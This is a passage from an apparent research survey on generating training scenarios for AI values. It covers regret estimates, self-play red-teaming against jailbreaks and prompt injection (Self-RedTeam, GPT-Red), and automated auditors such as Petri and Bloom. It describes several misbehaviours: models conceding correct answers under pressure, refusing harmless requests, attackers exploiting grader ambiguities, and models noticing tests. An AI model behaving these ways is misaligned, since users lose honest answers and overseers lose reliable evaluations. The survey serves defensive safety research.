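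A value-prompted copy, which is the same model with the written values in its context, can separate a behavioral weakness from a lack of knowledge. For example, the values might include a passage about not abandoning a correct answer under social pressure. If the copy keeps its correct answer and scores 0.9 where the original scored 0.2, the gap of 0.7 reveals the weakness. If the question is too obscure for either to answer, the copy will usually fail too, because the values add no medical knowledge, so the gap is correctly close to zero.

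In the table, a reply that gives in scores 0.2 and one that holds firm scores 0.9.

| The assistant's eight replies | Best minus worst | Copy's score | Copy's score minus the assistant's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give in | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Four give in | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| One gives in | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| All give in, and so does the copy | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Subtracting the worst reply's score from the best gives the same result for an assistant that fails once in eight attempts as for one that fails half the time. That could help a developer who wants to find rare but serious failures, but it also makes the result sensitive to grading errors. If a judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between the best and worst of eight equally good replies will average about 0.28. Averages are steadier, and for online training Ye and colleagues compare the best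 reply with the average instead.

Before training, they also asked the model to rewrite the student's best reply to be more helpful and better reasoned, which raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 60.1% to 61.9%. They used the improved replies only for training, but these could also serve as a higher standard for measuring regret.

### PolicyAlign

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, built a training method around a copy that has written safety rules in its context. It belongs to a family of methods that train a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes the general technique, in which the student learns from its own replies instead of imitating finished ones. PolicyAlign works like this:

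1. A stronger language model reads the rules and invents requests that would lead a model to break them.
2. The student replies to each request without the rules, and the copy replies with them.
3. The method scores each request by how far the copy's reply departs from what the student would write, and keeps the highest-scoring requests.
4. The student replies to these requests again. At each token (a word or part of a word), training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the copy's.

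The score in step 3 is

s(x) = ℓ(y_student | x) − ℓ(y_copy | x),

where ℓ(y | x) is the average log-probability per token that the student, without the rules, assigns to reply y. If the student's own reply averages −0.5 and the copy's averages −2.0, the score is 1.5. The student then finds a typical token of its own reply about 4.5 times as probable as one in the copy's reply.

An assistant that always gives in to physicians would probably assign a very low probability to a firm reply, so this score should detect the case that eva misses. But it measures how different the copy's reply is, not how much better. A copy could score highly by giving the same answer in an unusual style, or by behaving worse than the student. To estimate regret, a developer would have a judge grade several replies each from the student and the copy, then subtract the student's average grade from the copy's.

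Wu and colleagues compared their selection rule with random choice on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same amount of training. Defense success is the share of attacks the model resists.

| Set of attacks | Random choice | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.741 | 0.876 |
| Fortress | 0.720 | 0.842 |

Selection roughly halved the attacks that still succeeded, and the model's willingness to answer harmless requests stayed about the same. This is better evidence for choosing scenarios than eva's, because it concerns behavior that written rules are meant to govern. But random choice achieved about 73% of the improvement over the untrained model on both sets. The score may have helped partly by removing badly written requests, which a simpler quality check might have done as well.

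### How good a standard is the copy?

Wu and colleagues also report results for the model with the rules in its context and no further training, which show how well the initial copy follows those rules. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Fortress attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3% | 61.0% | 94.4% |
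| With the rules in its context | 33.3% | 43.2% | 85.2% |
| After PolicyAlign | 12.4% | 15.4% | 88.8% |

The trained student did better than the initial copy on all three measures. Much better behavior was therefore achievable than the copy showed at the start, and a regret estimate based on the initial copy would have been too low. The student may have done better partly because Wu and colleagues kept updating the copy as a moving average of the student, so the copy improved during training. In Qwen2.5-14B the copy was more reliable, with 12.6% and 16.6% of the attacks succeeding.

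The rules also made the copy more reluctant to answer harmless requests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share it answered fully fell from 92.0% to 68.8%. If a generator had proposed harmless requests, PolicyAlign's score could have selected those that only the copy refused, and training would have taught the student to refuse them too. A judge that penalized needless refusals would give the copy a lower score than the student, so an estimate based on judged scores would exclude these requests.

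The choice of context also matters. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) studied copies that see a worked solution to a reasoning problem. Replacing one valid solution with another could substantially change the copy's predictions, even when the problem and the student's work so far stayed the same. They recommend showing the copy several partial versions of the solution and averaging the results. For values, a developer could similarly use several passages or paraphrases and check whether the gap persists. Wu and colleagues warn that models follow rules less reliably as the rules get longer and more complex, which is a reason to give the copy only the relevant part of a long constitution.

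### More than one turn

PolicyAlign's tests covered only single-turn text requests, and longer conversations make the comparison harder. If the student concedes in its second message and the copy doesn't, the simulated user will answer them differently, and from then on the two are in different scenarios.

A developer could let the student and the copy each have a whole conversation with the same simulated user, then compare their final scores. This matches how PAIRED compares two agents in one maze, but the user's replies add randomness, so a reliable estimate would take many conversations. Alternatively, the copy could reply at each point in the student's own conversation. That needs fewer conversations, but the copy may stick to a concession the student has already made, and would then look no better than the student.

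The estimate also depends on when the conversation is scored. In the SPINE conversations, Tang and colleagues found that models better at resisting pressure were also more likely to return to the correct position after partly conceding. Scoring only the first concession would therefore overestimate these models' regret.

Results on harmful requests may not apply to factual disputes either. Models resisted pressure better when a user pushed an unethical request than a false belief. Tang and colleagues point out that harmlessness training penalizes endorsing stereotypes, but no equivalent training teaches a model to maintain a correct fact against a persistent user. Safety rules in the context may work well partly because training has already taught the model to refuse. A copy told to stand by correct answers might have less relevant training to rely on.

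### Disagreement among models

A developer could also compare the student with other models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests on which models disagree. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions in which the user clearly favored one value. After the researchers removed failed attempts, over 410,000 scenarios remained.

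Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then placed every model's reply on the scale. The disagreement on request x is

D(x) = max over v of SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r₁₂ᵛ),

where v is either of the two values, rᵢᵛ is model i's position and SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high. In a subset of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

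They then had three language models judge whether five OpenAI models' replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five replies in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. When the researchers grouped scenarios by level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest.

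Disagreement therefore helps locate problems, but many of these problems were in the written rules. If five different replies all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. In one example, answering a request risked breaking a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. Rewriting the rules would be better than training on the scenario.

Disagreement also doesn't show whether the student is the one at fault. Suppose eleven models hold firm against the physician, scoring 6 for intellectual honesty, and the student gives in and scores 0. The standard deviation is 1.66, which counts as high. It would be the same if the student held firm and the other eleven gave in. In the study, models that differed sharply from at least nine others were sometimes at fault, as when Grok 4 told an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose. Other outliers were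 Claude models that refused to write a grieving user a letter in a late father's voice, which most models were willing to do. To estimate regret from disagreement, a judge would have to score all the replies and use the best score as the standard.

### Faults that the student and the substitute share

If all twelve models give in, disagreement is zero. For example, the OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this violated the Model Spec's instruction to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Some readers will think the refusal was right and the instruction wrong, but comparing these models would not have revealed that the two conflict.

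*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These results concern facts and predictions, so they don't establish how often models share faults in their values, but they are a reason not to treat twelve models' judgments as independent.

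A value-prompted copy is even more likely to share the student's faults, because it is the same model. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply Claude's constitution. The researchers broke it into 329 separately scored behaviors, had three open models rank replies using the constitution as a guide, and estimated how much each of 89 behaviors affected a reply's rank. Sycophancy raised a reply's rank with Gemma 3 12B, although the constitution discourages it. It had almost no effect with Qwen3 14B and lowered the rank with GPT-OSS 20B. A model may write better replies than the ones it prefers, but the Gemma result shows that giving a model the values doesn't always overcome a habit. A Gemma copy might give in to the physician too, as in the last row of the eight-reply table.

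A larger model or one from another developer could serve as the reference instead. For pushback, a developer can also remove the user's objection and compare the replies. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a conversation with and without the user's challenge. Gaebler and colleagues have their judge compare a reply with fresh replies to a prompt that leaves out the user's opinion. If the assistant gives the right dose when nobody objects and a wrong one when the physician does, the comparison reveals the failure even if the copy would also have given in.

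But some changes of answer are valid corrections. In about 760,000 replays with eleven models, Huang and Zhang saw one model work through a problem again and correct itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. How the models ranked when users asserted the opposite answer barely predicted how they ranked when users only expressed doubt. A developer would need to measure regret for both kinds of user, on questions with known answers.

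### When the reward model is wrong

Reward models can have the same weakness that a developer wants to correct. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where each preferred the right answer if the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation reduced several simpler biases, such as a preference for confident wording. This did not work for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other problems.

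The score in eva can't reveal such an error. If four of the assistant's eight replies give in and four hold firm, reversing their scores leaves the gap at 0.7, so the generator selects the conversation either way. With the scores reversed, training then teaches the assistant to concede. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards. Those are the replies eva chooses from, because it treats the highest-scoring sample as the best behavior. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases and that the rewritten prompts may be unlike those the reward model was trained on. They suggest continuing to train the reward model alongside the student.

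PolicyAlign avoids this error because it uses no reward model to select requests or train the student, but it depends on the copy applying the values correctly. A developer could use each method to check the other. If the copy behaves very differently from the student but the judge scores the copy's reply no higher, a person should read both replies. The copy may have misapplied the values, or the judge may be biased toward agreement.

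### Values on which people differ

Regret also assumes that one reply is better than another, but reasonable people sometimes disagree about which. Zhang and colleagues tested a request about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One reply emphasized fairness and another the market, and the researchers considered both reasonable, although each departed from the Model Spec's call for objectivity. The study's three judges also disagreed often. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and overall agreement beyond chance was moderate (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect). Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of replies and o3 in 35.5%, so a generator's choice of scenarios would depend on which judge it used.

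Suppose one judge gives the fairness reply 0.9 and the market reply 0.4, and another reverses the scores. Whichever reply the assistant gives, one judge will find a regret of 0.5. A generator that relied on a single judge would keep selecting the request until the assistant adopted that judge's politics. Gaebler and colleagues observe that neither a constitution nor data about people's preferences settles whose values a model should reflect.

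A cautious developer could measure regret with several judges who interpret the values differently and use the smallest result. The pricing request would then have a regret of zero, because one judge always approves. The dispute over the dose would still have a high regret, because giving in to a false medical claim should score badly under any sensible interpretation. This rule would miss some real failures because one judge was too lenient, so people would still need to review the scenarios on which the judges disagreed.

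## Do opponents trained against a model keep finding new weaknesses?

In self-play, an attacker and a defender train against each other at the same time. The attacker earns reward when the defender behaves badly, so once the defender learns to handle one attack, the attacker has to find another. The judge only decides which side won, so nobody needs to estimate the best achievable score in a conversation. Almost all the evidence on language models concerns jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an assistant reads while working for a user.

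### How the game works

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained one language model to attack another, with reward from a classifier that detects toxic replies. The model under attack did not change. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained the defending model too. The two models alternated, with the defender training for 200 steps on the attacker's latest prompts and the attacker then training for 400 steps against the updated defender.

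Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single model play both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025. One round works like this:

1. Draw a short request, which is harmful half of the time and harmless the other half.
2. The model, as attacker, rewrites the request. A harmful request should look more innocent and a harmless one more suspicious, but neither should change its real purpose.
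3. The same model, as defender, replies without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A judge decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. The defender earns reward for a harmless reply, and for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a bonus if the rewritten request kept its purpose.

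The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. The bonus is a validity check that keeps the two kinds of request in balance. The check didn't always work, since only about 60% of the attacker's rewrites kept their purpose when it trained against a fixed defender.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at OpenAI that mainly concerns prompt injection. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, can edit only one tool result or a few unprotected files, because a real outsider couldn't alter the rest. Programs and language models check each attack, and an invalid one gets no reward. To succeed, the defender must both resist the attack and finish the user's original task.

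### Winning compared with regret

An attacker in a win-or-lose game tries to lower the defender's score, which is the same rule that produced unreachable goals in mazes. The rule works better here because a good reply is nearly always available. The defender can refuse a harmful request, answer a harmless one or ignore a planted instruction. If the best achievable score is the same number c in every scenario, then

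Regret(s, π) = c − U(s, π),

and the scenario with the lowest score is also the one with the highest regret. Validity checks help to keep this true by removing scenarios that have no good reply.

The checks are imperfect, and some of the attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained learned to exploit ambiguities in the defender's instructions or in the program that graded the result. If the grader marks a sensible reply as a violation, the attacker wins although the defender has done nothing wrong. A regret generator would ignore such a case if the best available reply also failed.

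Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker and defender shouldn't have exactly opposite rewards. If they did, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues also train the attacker and defender as separate models, because they think a model that can write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender.

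Self-play has a worst-case guarantee similar to the one for minimax regret. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, no prompt can lead to a reply that the judge scores below zero. They assume that a plain refusal always scores zero, so the defender can always score at least zero by refusing. But a defender that refused every prompt would also meet this bound, so the guarantee doesn't cover usefulness.

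Self-play also does not always reach equilibrium. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes new opponents trained to beat simulated robots that had learned by self-play. The opponents won by confusing the robots rather than by playing well, which showed that the robots' training had not reached equilibrium. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) reports similar weaknesses in two other games and proposes training against a population of opponents.

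### Does an adaptive opponent help?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Training for both versions also included ordinary conversation, to preserve the quality of their replies.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
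| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better than training on fixed attacks on three of these tests and about equally well on the fourth. The model trained on fixed attacks was almost perfectly harmless against those attacks, so its weaker results elsewhere look like overfitting. The two methods took about the same total time on another model with 8 billion parameters, so extra computation probably doesn't explain self-play's advantage.

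Self-play helped less against an attack method that plans over several turns. The attack's success rate fell from 76% to 66% against the 14-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 80% against the 7-billion-parameter version. Each training game consisted of one request and one reply. An assistant that gives in on the twelfth turn of an argument might need to train on games that long.

Wallace and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. Some defenders trained against attackers that never learned, though one of these attackers could test its attacks on the defender before submitting them. Defenders trained by self-play improved faster on unfamiliar attacks and finished with the best results.

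An adaptive attacker also has to be good enough to challenge the defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that when both sides started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first, then alternated between the two sides every ten steps. They also normalized each type of reward before combining them, so that no single type would outweigh the others.

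They tested these choices by changing one at a time. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless requests the model answered. Each figure is the average of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
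| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |
| Rewards combined before normalizing | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Sides alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |

The full method was the safest on average, but three runs with this much variation can't establish how much each part contributed. Usefulness hardly changed, probably because every version kept training on harmless requests. The experiment also had no defender trained against a fixed attacker, so it doesn't show how much the defender gained from training against one that adapts.

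A stronger attacker seemed to produce a safer defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice the size, the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%.

### Attackers that settle on one tactic

An attacker can keep succeeding without finding new weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues show that, in theory, an attacker with no reward for variety ends up using only the prompt that draws the worst reply. They therefore rewarded prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning. Attacks written by people succeeded 10.9% of the time against a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, 9.3% against one trained with an adaptive attacker, and 4.5% when that attacker was also rewarded for variety. Most of the benefit of training against an adaptive attacker therefore depended on keeping the attacks varied.

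Liu and colleagues found that an adaptive defender can make attacks more varied. They sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. When the defender was fixed, the attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and its attacks became steadily less varied during training. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, a measure that gives little weight to rarely used ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6, which is a clear improvement but still a small part of the list.

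In the Microsoft study, the attacker increasingly relied on a few ways of framing its requests, even though it and the defender were adapting to each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this is why the defender remained weak on DAN, whose attacks look different. They tried two methods of keeping the attacker's word choices random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the word choices random, but the attacker's main tactic stayed the same.

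In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues also saw attackers settle on a narrow class of tactics. They solved this by training attackers against many defenders at once, especially ones resistant to different attacks. In one run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. For value training, a developer could similarly use several versions of an assistant, some too ready to agree with users and others too stubborn.

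Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, treat the attacker's collapse and the defender's forgetting as parts of the same problem. They divide attacks into 120 cells by type of harm and style, much like the grids in quality-diversity search. If p is the share of attacks in each cell and H is entropy, their measure of variety is

H(p) / log 120.

The score equals 1 when the attacker uses every cell equally. An attacker that spread its attempts evenly over only six cells would score about 0.37. The attacker earns a bonus for adding to cells it has rarely used, and the bonus is halved if the attack fails.

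Their measure of forgetting takes attacks that worked at an earlier time t₀ and compares how often they work now:

F(t₀, t) = average of [success rate at t − success rate at t₀].

A positive value means the defender has become more vulnerable to old attacks. To prevent this, the method stores successful attacks in a pool and keeps testing them. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated success rate is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). After one success and one failure, the estimate is one half, so the attack stays in the pool. The counts shrink by 10% each round, so estimates based on old results become less certain and the method is more likely to retest those attacks.

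Yu and colleagues report that this produces more varied attacks than earlier self-play methods and makes the defender more robust to unfamiliar attacks. But the attacker names its own cell, so it could collect the bonus by giving the same tactic different labels. The researchers check for this after training.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) instead brings learnability into self-play by giving more weight to tasks where the defender's results vary between attempts. Attacks that always succeed therefore get less weight.

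### GPT-Red's results

GPT-Red is the largest test of self-play for safety so far. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computation as OpenAI does for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's models.

In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist a tactic, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. This is good evidence that the two sides were not just cycling through the same tactics, since an attacker that had forgotten its old tactics should have done worse against old defenders. The defender's resistance to unfamiliar attacks also rose fairly steadily.

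OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-Red and human testers attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios absent from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from testing attacks before submitting one. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could test its attacks first.

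OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write training attacks for GPT-5.6, a model from mid-2026. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all coding tasks in which the model works with files and tools. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted over 50% of the attacks, and 89% in the best case. In a repeat of a public competition from 2025, under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people had written for that competition.

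The gap between these results shows how much a model's resistance depends on its familiarity with the attacks. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a chat message, succeed against GPT-5.6. That is far lower than the failure rate on the held-out tests, although those used injections hidden in tools and files. Even the competition exercise used the same attacker that had supplied the training attacks. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, attacks from a new search succeeded far more often against the trained model than attacks from the original search did. The equivalent test here would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues don't report doing this.

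### Refusing harmless requests

A defender can become safer by refusing more, so these results mean little without a measure of over-refusal. Liu and colleagues report an extreme case in which a safety method other than Self-RedTeam almost eliminated harmful replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam raised that share slightly, from 92.4% to 94.9%.

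The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | WildJailbreak, answered | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, reported by Liu and colleagues | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam, reported by Paulus and colleagues | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft method, smaller attacker | 95.6% | 95.6% |
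| Microsoft method, larger attacker | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The two XSTest figures for Self-RedTeam lead to opposite conclusions about whether it causes over-refusal. Liu and colleagues measured 94.8% for the untrained model, close to the figure in the table, so a different starting score explains little of the gap. The two groups may have used different trained models or test settings. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, a developer shouldn't rely on either figure alone.

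The Microsoft results also depend on the test. The larger attacker seems to have done little harm on XSTest, but on WildJailbreak refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, so much of the extra safety came with a loss of usefulness. When Bullwinkel and colleagues varied their method, they measured over-refusal only on XSTest, so they could have missed a similar increase.

Private reasoning greatly increased how often some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested answered harmless requests. After self-play, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 93.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests when it could reason first, but only 52.8% when it couldn't. A version of the same model whose safety training had been removed answered 80.6% with reasoning and 47.0% without. Including harmless requests in training therefore isn't always enough to prevent overrefusal. The share of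 harmful requests also matters, since a model trained on a mix that is half harmful may overestimate how common such requests are in ordinary use.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 did no worse on tests for over-refusal, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures. Requiring defenders to finish their tasks is a sensible protection, but it would not show whether a model had become more suspicious in conversations without a task.

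### From attacks to flattery

Prompt injection suits self-play unusually well because it involves a real opponent who wants the model to fail, and a program can often check whether the model leaked a file or followed a forbidden instruction. Zheng and colleagues hoped in 2024 to extend their game to helpfulness and mathematics. Many of the dispositions in value training have neither a clear opponent nor an outcome that a program can check.

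There appears to be no published study that trains an opponent alongside an assistant to make the assistant less sycophantic. None of the self-play studies above set out to train honesty or character either. The adaptive methods for sycophancy described earlier used agents that searched for better training data, while other work uses pressure that doesn't adapt to the model:

- *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) fine-tunes models on science questions where a simulated user disputes a correct answer. The training reply explains why the answer is right.
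- *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer. The model learns to reply to the second as it would to the first.
- Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, use reinforcement learning with separate rewards for resisting pressure, following the evidence, staying consistent, not simply agreeing, and being correct.

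Mohsin and Fox report that their training lowered one form of sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points, although the training prompts did not include that kind of pressure. A self-play method would have to improve on this to justify training a second learner.

Factual pushback is probably the easiest place to try. A developer could start with questions that have known answers and make the simulated user mistaken half the time. The opponent would win if the assistant abandoned a correct answer or rejected a valid correction. The users who are right would serve the same purpose as the harmless requests in Self-RedTeam.

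This game would need strict validity checks. Suppose the simulated user forges a laboratory report so convincing that almost any careful assistant would change its answer. The best achievable score might then be 0.1. An assistant that changes its answer and scores 0 has a regret of only 0.1, but the opponent still gets full credit for a win. Over time, the opponent could learn to forge better documents instead of finding social pressure that the assistant should have resisted. To prevent this, a developer would have to forbid new evidence or go back to estimating the best achievable score.

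Flattery is harder to turn into a contest because the user often isn't trying to make the assistant fail. Someone who shares a first poem may want honest advice and still get exaggerated praise. An opponent rewarded for drawing out flattery might invent unusually needy or manipulative users instead of testing the ordinary conversations where most flattery happens. It could also win by finding poems that the judge rates wrongly, since no program can check how much praise a poem deserves.

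There may be no clear winner when an opponent tests the assistant's judgment, for example with a user's question about whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent. If a judge picked a winner anyway, the opponent would learn that judge's preferences as much as the assistant's weaknesses.

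## Are the failures found real, and does training remove them?

Regret generators, open-ended searches and trained opponents all produce conversations that a judge has marked as failures by the model. Before training on these conversations, a developer has to check that the failures would happen in ordinary use. After training, the developer has to check whether the model's disposition has changed, because a model can pass its training scenarios for other reasons.

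### How automated auditors work

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a seed instruction that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model under test calls. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for many kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user.

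Petri explores broadly. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behavior. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behavior and any example transcripts, then writes an account of how the behavior comes about.
2. It invents detailed scenarios that might bring the behavior out, including the user, the setting and any tools.
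3. An auditor runs each scenario, playing the user and the tools, until the behavior appears or the turns run out.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior is present. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

For the assistant under pushback, the description could be "abandons a correct answer although the user has given no new evidence." Bloom would generate the physicians and mechanics, simulate their arguments with the assistant, and measure how often this behavior occurs.

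To test Bloom, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. These results show that Bloom can detect a known difference, although a habit that a model follows on instruction may be easier to detect than one left over from training.

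The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. Agreement was highest for transcripts at the ends of the scale. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so another model might do worse as the judge.

The results also depend on which model acts as the auditor, playing the user. For one planted habit, growing steadily more peppy, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 6 points with most auditors but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A low rate can therefore mean that the auditor was bad at eliciting the behavior. When the researchers ran each scenario five times, those with middling average scores varied most from run to run. Learnability favors these scenarios, so a generator that uses it needs to run each scenario several times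 before ranking them.

### What a search for failures collects

The judge's mistakes, which any search for failures collects, matter most among the transcripts with the worst scores. Suppose a judge's score s is the true severity of a failure plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Among transcripts with score s, the average error is

(1 − r²) · (s − average score),

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true severity. If r is 0.86, about a quarter of the apparent severity of the worst transcripts is error. If r is 0.5, three quarters of it is. Bloom's 0.86 is a correlation of ranks on a small sample, so this is only a rough guide.

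The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are random, so it underestimates the share of false failures. If the judge mistakes curt replies for hostile ones, a generator can learn to write user messages that provoke curt replies, and the share of false failures will then grow as the search continues. This may have happened in the cybersecurity version of Rainbow Teaming, where the judge accepted every prompt but human experts rejected some.

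Asking the same judge to score a transcript again helps only if its mistakes are random. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues had models score the same transcripts five times. GPT-5's scores varied a lot, but Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, so repetition would not expose its errors.

A second judge is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example, where a student fails in 5 scenarios out of 100 and the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, only about a third of the flagged failures are real. If a second, equally accurate judge with unrelated errors has to agree, about 81% of the remaining failures are real. If the second judge instead repeats 55% of the first judge's mistakes, about 45% are real. Judges from the same developer might well share that many mistakes, so people still need to read a sample of what both judges flag.

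A judge can also correctly identify a failure in a situation that would rarely arise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, generate dilemmas for agents in medicine, finance, coding and cybersecurity. One model rates how sharp the conflict is, and another rewrites the story until the rating passes a threshold. The agent then picks from a list of actions, half of them harmful. Most of the ten models misbehaved in over 65% of these dilemmas. The result shows that models can make bad choices under pressure, but the rate is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in real tasks. Few real tasks come with such a list, and an agent choosing from it at random would pick a harmful action half the time.

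### Making the scenarios realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a filter, a second model that reads each of the auditor's messages before the model under test receives it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The researchers also rewrote the seed instructions with more background detail. In recent Claude models, the two changes together lowered the rate of remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone lowered it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%.

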